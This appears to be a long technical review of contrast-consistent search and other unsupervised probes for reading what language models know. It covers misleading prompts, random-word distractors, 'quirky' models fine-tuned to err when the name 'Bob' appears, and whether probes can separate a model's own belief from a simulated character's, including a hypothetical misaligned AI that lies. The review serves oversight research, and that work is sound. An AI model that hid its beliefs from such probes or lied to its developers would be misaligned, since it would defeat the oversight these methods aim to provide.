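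Choosing another layer did not help, because probes at every layer tested in Chinchilla also tended to predict Alice's view. In the experiments with false examples described earlier, by contrast, the early layers of several models gave better answers than the last one. A stated opinion may affect the activations at an earlier layer than false examples do. Chen and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, a small set of attention heads in early layers carries a stated opinion to the last token of the prompt several layers before the model retrieves its answer. Probing an earlier layer to avoid the model's final output might therefore still recover the opinion.

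The size of the effect depends on the model. Laurito and colleagues reran the test on their six smaller models and found that Alice's opinion often misled the unsupervised probes, but less severely than in the original test. A supervised probe still reached 85% on Mistral-7B.

### Opinion accuracy as a check

A probe with 50% ground-truth accuracy has missed the correct answer, but it could be responding to something else or only to noise. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also measured opinion accuracy, which is how often the probe's answer matches Alice's.

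The two scores constrain each other because Alice's opinions are random. On the half of the questions where Alice is right, the probe either matches both Alice and the correct answer or matches neither. On the other half, it matches exactly one of them. Let $g$ be the ground-truth accuracy, $o$ the opinion accuracy, and $u$ the probe's accuracy on the questions where Alice is right. Then

$$g + o = \tfrac{1}{2}(2u) + \tfrac{1}{2} = u + \tfrac{1}{2} \le \tfrac{3}{2}$$

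A probe that always matches Alice's opinion must have a ground-truth accuracy of exactly 50%, and one with a ground-truth accuracy of 90% can match her opinion at most 60% of the time. A probe therefore can't score highly on both measures. Together, the two scores distinguish a probe that tracks Alice's opinion from one that tracks neither her opinion nor the truth, which scores about 50% on both.

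Individual CCS runs need to be examined as well as the average. If half of the runs found the correct answer perfectly and the other half found Alice's opinion perfectly, accuracy would average 75% on both measures, although no single run would be 75% accurate on either.

Unlike ground-truth accuracy, opinion accuracy can be computed without knowing the correct answers. A researcher could take questions that nobody can answer, insert opinions at random, train CCS, and count how often the probe matches the opinions. A score far above 50% would be a reason to reject the probe, but one near 50% would show only that the probe isn't tracking the inserted opinions. It could still be tracking a common misconception or some other property that the researcher hadn't thought to insert.

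### Tracking an opinion or comparing two words

Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that they don't know whether the probe tracks what Alice believes. It might only detect whether two words in the text are the same. If the text says Alice thinks the review is "positive", the words match when the text ends in "positive" and differ when it ends in "negative". A probe that outputs 1 for matching words and 0 for different ones would have zero loss and always give Alice's opinion as its answer.

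If Alice calls a positive review negative, a probe for truth would output 1 for the text ending in "positive" and 0 for the one ending in "negative", so it would answer "positive". A probe for matching words would do the reverse and answer "negative". Both probes are perfectly consistent and confident. For the truth probe, the model has to work out the sentiment of the whole review and compare it with the final word. The word-matching probe only requires the model to compare the final word with one a few words earlier, which it could do without representing Alice as a person with beliefs.

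On this reading, in both the stated-opinion and random-word tests, the probe could be combining the final answer with another word in the prompt. The stated-opinion test would still show that CCS can fail to find the truth, but it would not show that language models represent Alice's beliefs and that CCS finds this representation instead of the model's knowledge.

The evidence from Chen and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because the information that early attention heads carry to the last token could simply be the option the user named.

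*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* uses a newer version of the test that makes direct word matching harder. Each prompt contains a school mathematics problem and two proposed solutions, one correct and one incorrect. The added sentence begins "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" and gives the number from one of the solutions, chosen at random. The prompt then claims that the first solution is more correct than the second, and one version of the contrast pair ends in "True" and the other in "False".

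The professor's statement doesn't contain "True" or "False", so to agree with the professor, the model has to find which solution contains the professor's number and work out whether the claim favours that solution. Adding the statement lowered the accuracy of most methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their ordinary accuracy when the researchers added punctuation to one of the solutions, and within 2 points when they changed its tense. This suggests that what somebody has said about the answer is more prominent to the model than the style of a solution. However, the researchers report how often the methods were correct, not how often they agreed with the professor, so some of the lost accuracy could have another cause.

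### An opinion that Alice never states

The third test, from the original paper, addresses the word-matching problem differently. For every question, the prompt includes the same description of how Alice tends to answer. It never gives her opinion on the question that the probe has to answer.

The task is to choose which of two topics fits a short text from the DBpedia dataset, which has fourteen topics, including company, animal and film. Each prompt begins with three worked examples in which Alice picks a topic. In the ordinary version, all of Alice's answers are correct. In the changed version, she correctly identifies an album but picks the wrong topic for two companies. This version describes Alice as an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid saying "Company", and after the third example it adds, "In the next example she again won't say Company." A new text and two choices follow. One prompt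 in the contrast pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1", and the other ends with her saying "Choice 2".

Farquhar and colleagues used texts about companies for half of the questions and texts about the other thirteen topics for the rest. They used only the questions that weren't about companies to decide which side of the probe meant "Choice 1", so accuracy on company texts could fall below 50%. A probe that gave Alice's answers would be right about all the other topics and wrong about every company.

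Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave Alice's answers on company texts, and the rest gave the correct topic. The runs differed only in their random starting weights. CCS did relatively well on the other topics, so the runs that gave Alice's answers hadn't simply failed to learn the task. The PCA probe and k-means mostly gave the correct topic for companies as well.

Comparing two words can't explain this result, because no fixed word in the prompt indicates the answer. Alice hasn't named a choice for the new text, and the correct topic is randomly listed as choice 1 or choice 2. To give Alice's answers, a probe must use a direction that depends on the text or the listed topics and treats companies differently from everything else.

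The model could still achieve this without much insight into Alice. Every question about a company lists "Company" as one of the two choices. Other questions list it only when it is the randomly chosen wrong topic, a 1 in 13 chance, so about 93% of the questions that list "Company" are about companies. The model could therefore reproduce Alice's behaviour almost perfectly by avoiding "Company" whenever it appears and otherwise picking the correct topic, a rule that is practically stated in the prompt.

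According to the prompt in this test, Alice avoids the word "Company" even when it would be the usual answer, so her answer is also not a false belief. A probe that gives this answer is tracking what Alice will say, not what she thinks the text is about. The wording of the contrast pair makes this even less surprising, because each text ends with a report of what Alice says. If Alice refuses to say "Company", the accurate text is the one in which she picks the other topic. A probe that classified this final sentence as true or false with perfect accuracy would therefore give the wrong topic for every company text.

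The stated-opinion test has a milder form of this problem. Its contrast pairs end in "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and according to the prompt, everyone copies Alice's answers. If the speaker also copies her, the sentence that agrees with Alice is true. The random-word test doesn't have this ambiguity because its final sentence is about the review itself.

The implied-opinion result is also hard to reproduce. With both versions of the prompt, CCS on T5-11B was right much more often on companies than on other topics, where it was right about 60% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues think it had mostly learned to detect whether a text was about a company. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high for all topics with both versions. The researchers suspect that repeating Alice's view more often might have changed this, but they did not test it.

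They also argue that the PCA probe and k-means are less safe than their accuracy suggests. In a plot of Chinchilla's activations, the changed prompt produced four clusters, which a method could in principle group either by the correct choice or by whether the text was about a company. The same was true of T5-FLAN-XXL, where they say the correct choice was more prominent partly by luck. The warning is reasonable, but separating companies from other topics isn't the same as representing Alice's opinion. Chinchilla's activations also separated companies from other topics with the ordinary prompt, though less clearly.

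Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in any of three other models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS runs were highly accurate on companies even with the anti-capitalist prompt. A few runs were near chance, but none came close to the 0% they would have scored by giving Alice's answers. The PCA probe classified every company text correctly. Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's view more clearly.

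They also measured the models' own output, which the original paper had not compared with the probes. The table shows the percentage of outputs that named the correct topic, first with the ordinary examples and then with the anti-capitalist ones.

| Model | Company texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96 → 39 | 98 → 62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 → 17 | 98 → 53 |
| Phi-2 | 98 → 39 | 94 → 90 |

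The prompt strongly affected the output of all three models. They were completing Alice's answer, and the wrong topic is the appropriate completion for a company, so they weren't necessarily making a mistake there. But Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were also less accurate on other topics, which Alice is supposed to answer correctly. They may have generalised too far from two examples in which Alice picks the wrong topic.

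On Mistral-7B, the prompt changed the output, but CCS still found the correct topic in most runs, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. This result also provides evidence from a left-to-right model, which the earlier tests on misleading prompts did not. On another model, the same kind of prompt made CCS fail in about half of the runs.

### Professor Smith and the careful instruction

The fourth test compares three ways a researcher might reasonably ask whether an answer from TruthfulQA is true, without adding a property for a probe to find. The default prompt gives the question and the answer and asks if the answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt begins with an instruction to interpret each question literally, research each answer carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt says that a Professor Smith was given the same instruction and that the professor's responses follow.

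Farquhar and colleagues took the text of the professor prompt from the original TruthfulQA paper, where it had made the models' written answers more accurate. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two prompts, especially the PCA probe and k-means. Plots of the activations also showed somewhat clearer groups of true and false answers with those two prompts. The results for the other models were less consistent. On T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt, while on T5-11B, the methods mostly stayed at chance with all three prompts.

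According to Farquhar and colleagues, such instructions shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge, because an instruction to take questions literally gives a model no new facts. They argue that the choice of prompt is therefore a free variable, and that the CCS loss gives no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another. Picking the most accurate prompt would require labels.

The instruction is arguably relevant to this dataset. TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions, so the default prompt leaves some doubt about whether "true" refers to the facts or to what people usually say, and the instruction removes that doubt. The literal prompt also improved accuracy without mentioning a professor, so the improvement doesn't require the model to simulate a particular expert. The test shows that the probes depend on wording, but not that they report a character's opinion.

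Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on TruthfulQA varied too much between runs for them to draw a conclusion, and they thought the dataset contained too many ambiguous questions. They therefore relied mainly on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements, many of which involve common misconceptions. The table shows average accuracy on CommonClaim in percent.

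| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA probe | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Model's output | 72 | 71 | 65 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts. The PCA probe was 15 points less accurate than the supervised one with the default prompt, but only 2 points less accurate with the other two. The instruction therefore seems to have made truth more prominent in the activations without increasing how much information about it a linear probe could extract. With the professor prompt, the accuracy of the model's output fell by 7 points, while the accuracy of CCS rose by 10.

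## Why the probe survives some misleading prompts and fails on others

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) kept its accuracy when the same absurd answers came before every question, but lost it when a character's opinion changed from one question to the next. The most likely explanation is that normalisation removes whatever a prompt adds equally to every question and leaves whatever varies. A varying opinion therefore remains alongside the truth, and the probe usually picks up whichever signal is stronger. This accounts for most of the results, but some prompts also weaken the truth signal, which normalisation can't correct.

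### How the tests differ

In the table, "altered" means that the probe's training texts contained the added text, and "ordinary" means that they did not.

| Added text | Same for every question? | Training prompts | Models and layers | What CCS did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd answers (2022) | Yes | Very probably altered | UnifiedQA, T5 and four others; last layer | Mostly kept its accuracy |
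| Request for the incorrect answer (2023) | Yes | Ordinary | UnifiedQA, T5, RoBERTa, DeBERTa; last layer | Held up best on UnifiedQA |
| Mention of the right or wrong answer (2023) | No, it follows the correct answer | Ordinary | The same four; last layer | Failed on DeBERTa |
| "Banana" or "Shed" | No, random | Altered | Chinchilla, layer 30 of 80; two T5 models, encoder output | Often found the word |
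| Alice's stated opinion | No, random | Altered | The same three | Mostly found the opinion |
| Description of Alice's habits | Yes | Altered | The same three | Split between Alice and truth on Chinchilla |

The tests differ in several ways at once, but T5-11B allows a fairly close comparison because Burns and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues both took activations from the end of its encoder. The absurd prefix did not lower the accuracy of CCS on this model, whereas Alice's opinion mostly replaced the correct answer. The PCA probe shows the same contrast, so the details of CCS training can't explain it. That leaves the added text as the explanation. The prefix is constant and unrelated to the question, while Alice's opinion varies and is about the question.

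### Whether the 2022 probe trained on the prefix

The comparison depends on whether Burns and colleagues trained their probes on prompts with the prefix or on ordinary prompts, which they never state outright. Three passages in their paper together imply that they trained new probes on prompts with the prefix. The appendix on formatting describes adding a prefix to each prompt, which is an empty string in the ordinary setting, and then computing the activations. According to the caption for the prefix results, the setting is the same as for the main results. The main experiments used activations from the same set of prompts for training and testing. In the main text, however, they mention only evaluating CCS on the misleading examples, which would also fit a probe trained on ordinary prompts.

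If the probe was retrained on the prefixed prompts, the 2022 result means that CCS could still find the truth in activations the prefix had disturbed. It doesn't show that a direction found on ordinary prompts would keep working. The 2023 tests examined that with four stronger prompts, and the results were good on UnifiedQA and bad on DeBERTa.

The probes used for both the 2022 results and the Alice tests were probably retrained on prompts containing the misleading text. If so, unfamiliarity can't explain why one kind of text misled the probe more than the other.

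### A toy model with two signals

A toy model shows why it matters whether the added text varies. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real network. For question $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". Let $o_i$ be 1 or −1 in the same way for the opinion in the prompt. Suppose that the normalised activation of the "yes" text minus that of the "no" text is

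$$d_i = a\,t_i\,u + b\,o_i\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length one, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the truth signal and the opinion signal.

A prefix that never changes adds one fixed vector to every "yes" text and perhaps another to every "no" text, and normalisation removes both. Normalisation also removes an opinion that never changes. If every prompt said "Alice thinks it is positive", $o_i$ would always be 1 and the second term would be the fixed vector $bv$.

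Now let the opinion vary at random, independently of the truth. At an angle $\theta$ from $u$ toward $v$, the variance that the PCA probe maximises is

$$a^2\cos^2\theta + b^2\sin^2\theta$$

The variance is largest along the truth direction $u$ if $a > b$, and along the opinion direction $v$ if $b > a$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, it is 1 along $u$ and 4 along $v$. The probe's direction is therefore $v$, and its answers match the opinion on every question and the truth on half of them. The opinion doesn't weaken the truth signal, so a supervised probe can still recover it.

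Opinions in real text are usually better than random. Suppose that Alice is right about 80% of the questions, equally often for "yes" and "no". The two signals are now correlated, and the direction of greatest variance tilts by about 19 degrees from $v$ toward $u$. The probe's score for each question is then about

$$0.33\,t_i + 1.89\,o_i$$

Alice's opinion still determines the sign every time. The probe is 80% accurate, but it is wrong on every question that Alice gets wrong. A researcher can't see this from overall accuracy and would have to examine those questions separately. If Alice were right only 20% of the time, the probe would still follow her, and reporting the better of the two labellings would again give 80%.

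CCS behaves a little differently in the toy model because truth and opinion both satisfy the consistency condition, so the outcome depends partly on the random start. Suppose the two texts in each pair lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero and the probe has no constant term. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and an independent opinion, about 70% of random starts lie on the side where the opinion decides the answer. Gradient descent in small steps then keeps each run on the side where it began. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would usually select one that follows the opinion, since the stronger signal produces more confident outputs.

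Several of Farquhar and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On DBpedia, where the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the random word, the PCA probe mostly found the correct answer. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a single statement of Alice's opinion did not mislead the probe but repeated statements did, as expected if repetition increased $b$ until it exceeded $a$.

The Chinchilla results fit this explanation less well. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, the CCS runs did not split into two kinds, and when they included random words, the runs that missed the word did not recover the sentiment either. Real activations contain many more than two signals, so a run that misses the strongest one need not find the truth.

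### Where the toy model breaks down

The toy model treats the strength of the truth signal as fixed, but a misleading prefix can reduce it. This probably happened in UnifiedQA's decoder. The prefix reduced CCS's accuracy there almost as much as it reduced the accuracy of the model's output, although the same prefix left the encoder unaffected. Subtracting an average can't restore a weakened signal because it only removes what the prefix adds.

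Wording that stays the same can also imply answers that vary. The description of Alice as an anti-capitalist is identical in every prompt, but it implies a wrong answer for the half of the texts that were about companies and a right answer for the rest, so $o_i$ varied independently of $t_i$. Whether the probe survives a misleading prompt therefore depends on whether the implied answer varies.

The request for the incorrect answer is a special case. It is also a fixed text, but the answer it asks for is always the opposite of the truth, so $o_i = -t_i$. A probe that learned $u$ from ordinary prompts would be unaffected, because $v$ is perpendicular to $u$. This fits UnifiedQA, whose output followed the request while CCS barely changed. A probe trained on the altered prompts would also sort the questions perfectly, because truth and the requested answer now form a single signal:

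$$d_i = t_i\,(a\,u - b\,v)$$

A test can't show whether the probe follows the truth or a simulated opinion unless that opinion is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

DeBERTa's failure requires dropping the assumption that the directions are perpendicular. Suppose that they have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and that the prompt always mentions the wrong answer. With the same strengths as before, a probe that learned $u$ from ordinary prompts would give the score

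$$t_i + 2 \times 0.6 \times (-t_i) = -0.2\,t_i$$

and get every question wrong. It would have been perfect on ordinary prompts, where the second signal was absent. Supervised training on ordinary prompts wouldn't help either, because nothing in those prompts separates the two signals. Under the other explanation given earlier, that the mention changed DeBERTa's assessment of the answers, $a$ itself would have become negative.

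The toy model also doesn't predict which signal will be stronger. One has to measure that for each model and prompt, using questions with known answers.

### How probes respond to surrounding statements

The toy model assumes that a prompt adds a second signal without changing the first. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) provides a test of this assumption by measuring how a probe's output for a sentence changes with the sentences before it.

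They used two unsupervised methods, CCS and a new variant called contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a plane across which the two activations in each pair are mirror images. They also used two supervised methods, logistic regression and a method that takes the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones.

The first dataset, EntailmentBank, consists of school science questions. Each prompt gives a question with two options, some relevant facts such as "Fog is made of water droplets", and then one of the options as a proposed answer. Each fact is followed by a label of correct or incorrect, and so is the proposed answer. The two prompts in a contrast pair differ only in the label on the proposed answer. The facts support the right option, so a prompt that labels them incorrect is misleading. In the second dataset, SNLI, the prompt gives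 a caption for a picture the model can't see, followed by a statement that the caption either supports or contradicts.

A CCS probe used activations from Llama-2-7b to estimate the probability that these answers and statements were true. The table shows the average estimates. The training prompts described all the facts and captions as correct.

| What the prompt calls the facts or caption | Right answer (EntailmentBank) | Wrong answer (EntailmentBank) | Supported statement (SNLI) | Contradicted statement (SNLI) |
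|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Incorrect | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

On the science questions, calling the facts incorrect reduced CCS's gap between right and wrong answers from 0.71 to 0.12, even though the misleading text did the same thing in every prompt. The gap for logistic regression also fell, from 0.82 to 0.20, so the effect is not specific to unsupervised training. It also appeared when CCS was trained on prompts without any facts. That probe separated the answers much less, but calling the facts incorrect still reduced its gap from 0.16 to 0.04.

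On the picture captions, the same change made little difference, and the probe still treated the rejected caption as mostly reliable. The same method and model gave nearly opposite results on the two kinds of material. The choice of layer may explain some of this, because the figures come from the most accurate layer for each dataset, which was layer 28 for the science questions and layer 18 for the captions.

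Schouten and colleagues also replaced the facts with strings of random letters or with unrelated facts. Neither should affect whether an answer is true. For the CCS probe trained without facts, random letters changed the output about 0.95 times as much as the real facts did, and unrelated facts changed it 1.08 times as much. The real facts moved this probe only slightly on average, which inflates these ratios. For the probe trained with facts, the ratios were 0.48 for random letters and 0.55 for unrelated facts.

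The toy model doesn't predict that random letters would affect the probe. Both texts in a contrast pair contain the same letters, so anything the letters simply added would cancel when the probe compares the two. The letters must have changed how the language model represented the proposed answer. They don't favour either answer, so they act more like noise than a rival opinion, but noise can also make the truth harder to find.

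Choosing another layer would not avoid the problem. In Llama-2-7b on the science questions, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was unaffected by the surrounding facts and still did better than chance. Some sensitivity to context is also desirable, since a probe unaffected by the caption would be useless on SNLI, where nothing else in the prompt describes the picture.

They also changed activations directly in Llama-2-13b, shifting those of facts that the prompt called correct toward "false" along a probe's direction. This lowered the probability of answers that those facts supported by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the probability of answers that they contradicted. The direction from contrast-consistent reflection had a larger effect than the one from logistic regression. These results suggest that the model uses information along these directions when it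 combines statements, so some of the sensitivity to context comes from the model itself.

The effect of instruction tuning is unclear. Whether the prompt called the facts correct affected the probes more in the later layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct than in those of the untuned OLMo-7B. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues suspected the opposite, that tuning had made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust to Alice's opinion. Each conclusion is based on one pair of models.

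### Models trained to err when one name appears

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) allows a comparison between constant and varying prompts within the same models. Its 96 models come from fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve datasets. Like the models described earlier, each makes systematic errors when the prompt contains "Bob" but answers correctly when it contains "Alice". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

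The researchers scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To set a floor, they trained a supervised probe on Bob's labels in prompts with "Bob", and it scored 0.53 against the correct answers. To set a ceiling, they trained one on correct labels in prompts with "Alice", and it scored 0.89. They then calculated how much of the gap between these two scores each method recovered.

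CCS and the PCA probe were trained only on prompts with "Alice" and tested on prompts with "Bob". Each recovered 66% of the gap, which is a score of about 0.77, so they mostly separated true from false answers in prompts where the model's training made its output systematically wrong. Every prompt used to train the probes had the same name, so normalisation would have removed the name's direct effect.

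A harder test trained the probes only on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them only on hard questions with "Bob". CCS and the PCA probe each recovered 54% of the gap, which implies a score of about 0.71. Mallen and colleagues then trained the probes on all the prompts together, with both names and every level of difficulty, and tested them on the same hard questions. This time CCS recovered 15% of the gap and the PCA probe 36%, which implies scores of about 0.58 and 0.65.

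The probes did worse when trained on all the prompts, even though this gave them more data, including data of the kind in the test. The toy model suggests a reason. When the training set includes both names, the name varies between questions, and so does whether the language model is about to answer correctly. Either could combine with the answer word to form a signal that the probe finds instead of truth. But this training set also added hard questions, on which the truth signal may be weaker, and Mallen and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two changes.

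Their experiment on wording is easier to interpret. For Mistral-7B, they compared three ways of writing the questions, again testing on hard questions with "Bob". The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered.

| Wording of the questions | CCS, trained on easy "Alice" | PCA probe, trained on easy "Alice" | CCS, trained on all prompts | PCA probe, trained on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
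| One template | 67 | 59 | 23 | 35 |
| At least ten templates, chosen at random | −1 | 6 | −5 | −5 |
| Varied text in a fixed format | 52 | 64 | 39 | 67 |

With randomly chosen templates, both probes fell to about the floor, although the model's own output was not significantly worse. The training prompts with "Alice" did not vary any character's opinion, so variation in wording was enough to keep these methods from recovering the truth. Burns and colleagues also used several wordings, but they normalised the activations separately for each one, which may have prevented this problem.

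The fixed format surrounds the varied text with labels and ends with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" Here the PCA probe did slightly better when trained on both names than when trained on "Alice" alone, so varying the name doesn't always make the probe track the name instead of truth. The final question may have made truth more prominent, much as the instruction to avoid common myths did in the TruthfulQA tests.

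CCS and the PCA probe rarely switched to Bob's answers when the prompt contained "Bob". A probe's accuracy on easy questions with "Alice" also tended to predict its accuracy on hard questions with "Bob". However, the fine-tuning may make this result too favourable. It taught each model a single task with two sets of answers, and Mallen and colleagues caution that the activations did not have to hold much other knowledge alongside these answers. They consider it implausible that an ordinary model keeps a separate, readable record of every person's answers in every context.

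## Whether the model's own belief can be told apart from a simulated person's

A probe that finds a truth-like feature may have found what the model represents as true, or what it represents some person as believing. In 2022, Burns argued that a model would hold only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify each one. Critics replied that a model trained to imitate people would hold many, and that nobody knows what property distinguishes the model's own belief. Experiments from 2026 show that some probes can separate the facts from the claims of a plainly misinformed character, but these probes mostly rely on correct labels. None of the experiments separates a model's own belief from that of a well-informed person.

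### Why there might be only a few candidates

Burns's argument is about a future language model that knows more than people do and doesn't try to hide its internal representations. The first claim is that this model would represent whether a statement is true even when no person knew the answer. Suppose a prompt contains several extremely hard questions with their correct answers, followed by one more question. A good enough text predictor should continue with another correct answer if it knows one. To do so, it has to detect that the earlier answers were true, much as current models detect the sentiment of a review because it helps them predict the next words. Burns put the probability of the first claim at about 75–80%, largely because developers could adjust the prompt or the training if the model didn't represent truth by default.

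Burns also expected the model to compute few other features that behave like truth. It may help the model to compute whether an answer is true and whether a person would think so, but it rarely helps to compute whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt includes that question.

Researchers could then use contrast-consistent search (CCS) to list the candidates. They would find one direction with a low loss, then another whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first, and continue until they found no more. Roger's later search for multiple directions was a weaker version of this, because it only required the directions to be perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can give the same answers.

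If the model's own belief is on the list of candidates, a little extra information would identify it. Burns imagined needing one to three bits, enough to pick one of two to eight candidates, and thought that needing ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

Burns did not claim that the 2022 experiments distinguished a model's own belief from a simulated person's. Burns guessed that models of that time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and nothing beyond that. If so, CCS was accurate in 2022 because it found a feature for human opinion and was tested on questions where human opinion is correct. The results would then provide no evidence about whether CCS can find a model's own belief, because those models would have had no belief separate from human opinion.

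### Two tests for sorting the candidates

Burns's first test uses questions that no person can answer. On these, a feature for human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. The CCS loss would help separate the two, because its confidence term penalises probabilities near 0.5. But it would not penalise the arbitrary properties in Farquhar and colleagues' theorems, whose probabilities are as close to 0 or 1 on hard questions as on easy ones.

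An early reader objected that a simulated person can be just as confident as the model. People who think they have seen all the relevant evidence are sure of their answers even when somebody has deceived them, like a guard watching footage from a tampered camera. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people plainly have no opinion. The reader agreed that this might work.

This is a good reply if the only alternative is that the direction represents a simulated ordinary person's opinion. But the test uses questions on which people have no opinion, and its result matters most for questions on which they are confidently wrong. Anyone relying on the test has to assume that the direction that represented the model's belief on the first kind of question also represents it on the second.

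The second test is meant to tell the model's own belief apart from its idea of what a misaligned AI would say. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with its developers' goals, so it may have reasons to lie. Suppose researchers have found both candidates but don't know which is which. The simulated AI lies exactly where the two disagree. Burns suggested that deliberate lying requires keeping track of when one is lying, so the simulated AI's representations should predict the disagreements better than the honest candidate's do. Researchers could measure this without labels.

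This works only if the simulated character knows that it is lying. A sincerely mistaken character has no lies to keep track of, so we have no reason to expect its representations to predict the disagreements any better. Burns offered both tests as rough sketches, and none of the studies discussed here reports trying either one.

### The case for many believers

Huben, another early critic, doubted the list would be short. Language models are good at role-play, so a very capable one might represent hundreds of superhuman characters with different politics and outlooks. Their beliefs would overlap in complicated ways, and the majority might be wrong.

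The number of candidates doesn't by itself defeat Burns's argument, because going from 3 to 300 only raises the information required from 1.6 bits to 8.2. Getting that information is the harder problem. Questions with known answers rule out every candidate that gets them wrong, but they can't separate candidates that differ only on questions nobody can answer.

Errors in the probes make it difficult even to count the characters. Huben noted that CCS was wrong 29% of the time on average in the 2022 results. Suppose two characters disagree on 10% of questions, and a probe for each makes independent errors on 29% of them. The two probes would disagree on about 43% of questions. Two such probes for the same character would disagree on about 41%, so a researcher could easily mistake two characters for one.

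Huben acknowledged that the model's own knowledge might produce a stronger signal than anyone else's, but wanted this verified. The tests with Alice later showed that a stated opinion can produce a stronger signal than the model's own knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that features for other people's beliefs should be common because they help a model predict internet text, which reflects the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, famous people and superstitious people. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add, in a post about the same work, that the simulated believers needn't be human. A superintelligent model might simulate another superintelligent agent, or a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one point, since imagining that one is mistaken is a useful way to reason. Such a believer would be confident on questions that no person can answer, so it would pass Burns's first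 test. If it sincerely held its mistaken belief, the second test wouldn't catch it either.

Another early reader constructed an example with an extreme number of candidates. Suppose an activation has $d$ numbers and the model stores $d$ facts, each on its own coordinate. A statement of fact $i$ has 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and its negation has −1 at the same position. Now take any direction $w$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. It gives every statement and its negation opposite scores:

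$$w^\top x = w_i, \qquad w^\top(-x) = -w_i$$

All $2^d$ such directions are therefore consistent under negation. With three facts, the direction $(1, 1, 1)$ classifies all of them correctly, while $(1, 1, -1)$ matches a believer who is right about the first two and wrong about the third. With a hundred facts, there are about $10^{30}$ possible believers.

The reader thought it unlikely that real networks store facts one by one like this. But they might store groups of facts, such as the claims that one political party accepts and another rejects, and combine these groups in many ways. Someone else objected that a network's number of parameters limits how many features it can store. That limit applies to stored features, and the example has only $d$ of them. A linear probe can read $2^d$ combinations of these features, and those combinations are what matter for CCS.

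The reader also suggested a way to use the candidates without identifying the true one. To check whether a plan is dangerous, researchers could search for any prominent, consistent probe that classifies it differently from plans known to be safe, and reject the plan if they find one. If the model's own belief is among the candidates, this method never approves a plan that the model considers bad. But it can also reject good plans, since a single candidate that represents a misinformed person's beliefs is enough to block one. If 20 candidates each wrongly flag 5% of good plans, and their errors are independent, 64% of good plans would be rejected.

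There is little direct evidence about how many believers a real model represents. Farquhar and colleagues tried to demonstrate the problem with a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show that CCS would find the beliefs that went with the stance, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. They list several possible reasons, including a bug, a failure to generalise from the training statements and the limits of Chinchilla, the model they mostly used. Most of the researchers remained about 90–95% confident in their hypothesis, and one was 75% confident, though they say they had been more confident before the experiment.

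The failed experiment gives some support to Burns's expectation that a model doesn't compute every believer's view all the time. So does the judgement of Mallen and colleagues that ordinary models are unlikely to keep a readable record of everyone's answers in every context. But Burns's argument also requires the model's own belief to be among the few views it does compute. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that some features appear only with particular prompts and that the model's own knowledge may be one of them. If so, the prompt would determine whose view CCS finds, and the model's own might be absent.

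### Whether more consistency rules would help

Another suggestion in response to Burns was to check more rules of logic, such as those for "and", "or" and implication. Keeping a false picture of the world free of contradictions takes effort, just as lying consistently is harder for a person than telling the truth. A model might not do this for its simulated characters, in which case its own beliefs would be the most consistent.

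Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with more rules could avoid trivial distractions such as the random words "Banana" and "Shed". But Levinstein and Herrmann's encyclopedia example showed that such rules can't exclude a coherent set of false beliefs.

Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Each set determines, without contradiction, the answer to every compound question built from the ten with "and", "or" and "not", so requiring consistent answers to those compound questions would not eliminate any of the sets. Logical rules can eliminate more when the questions constrain one another, but using them then requires knowing in advance how the questions are related.

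The most consistent candidate might not be the model's own belief. Farquhar and colleagues note that even approximating the probabilities that follow from a set of beliefs is computationally very hard in general. They suspect that developers could build a dangerously capable system more easily than one with mostly coherent beliefs. If so, the beliefs of a simulated character with a simple, coherent doctrine could score better on consistency than the model's own.

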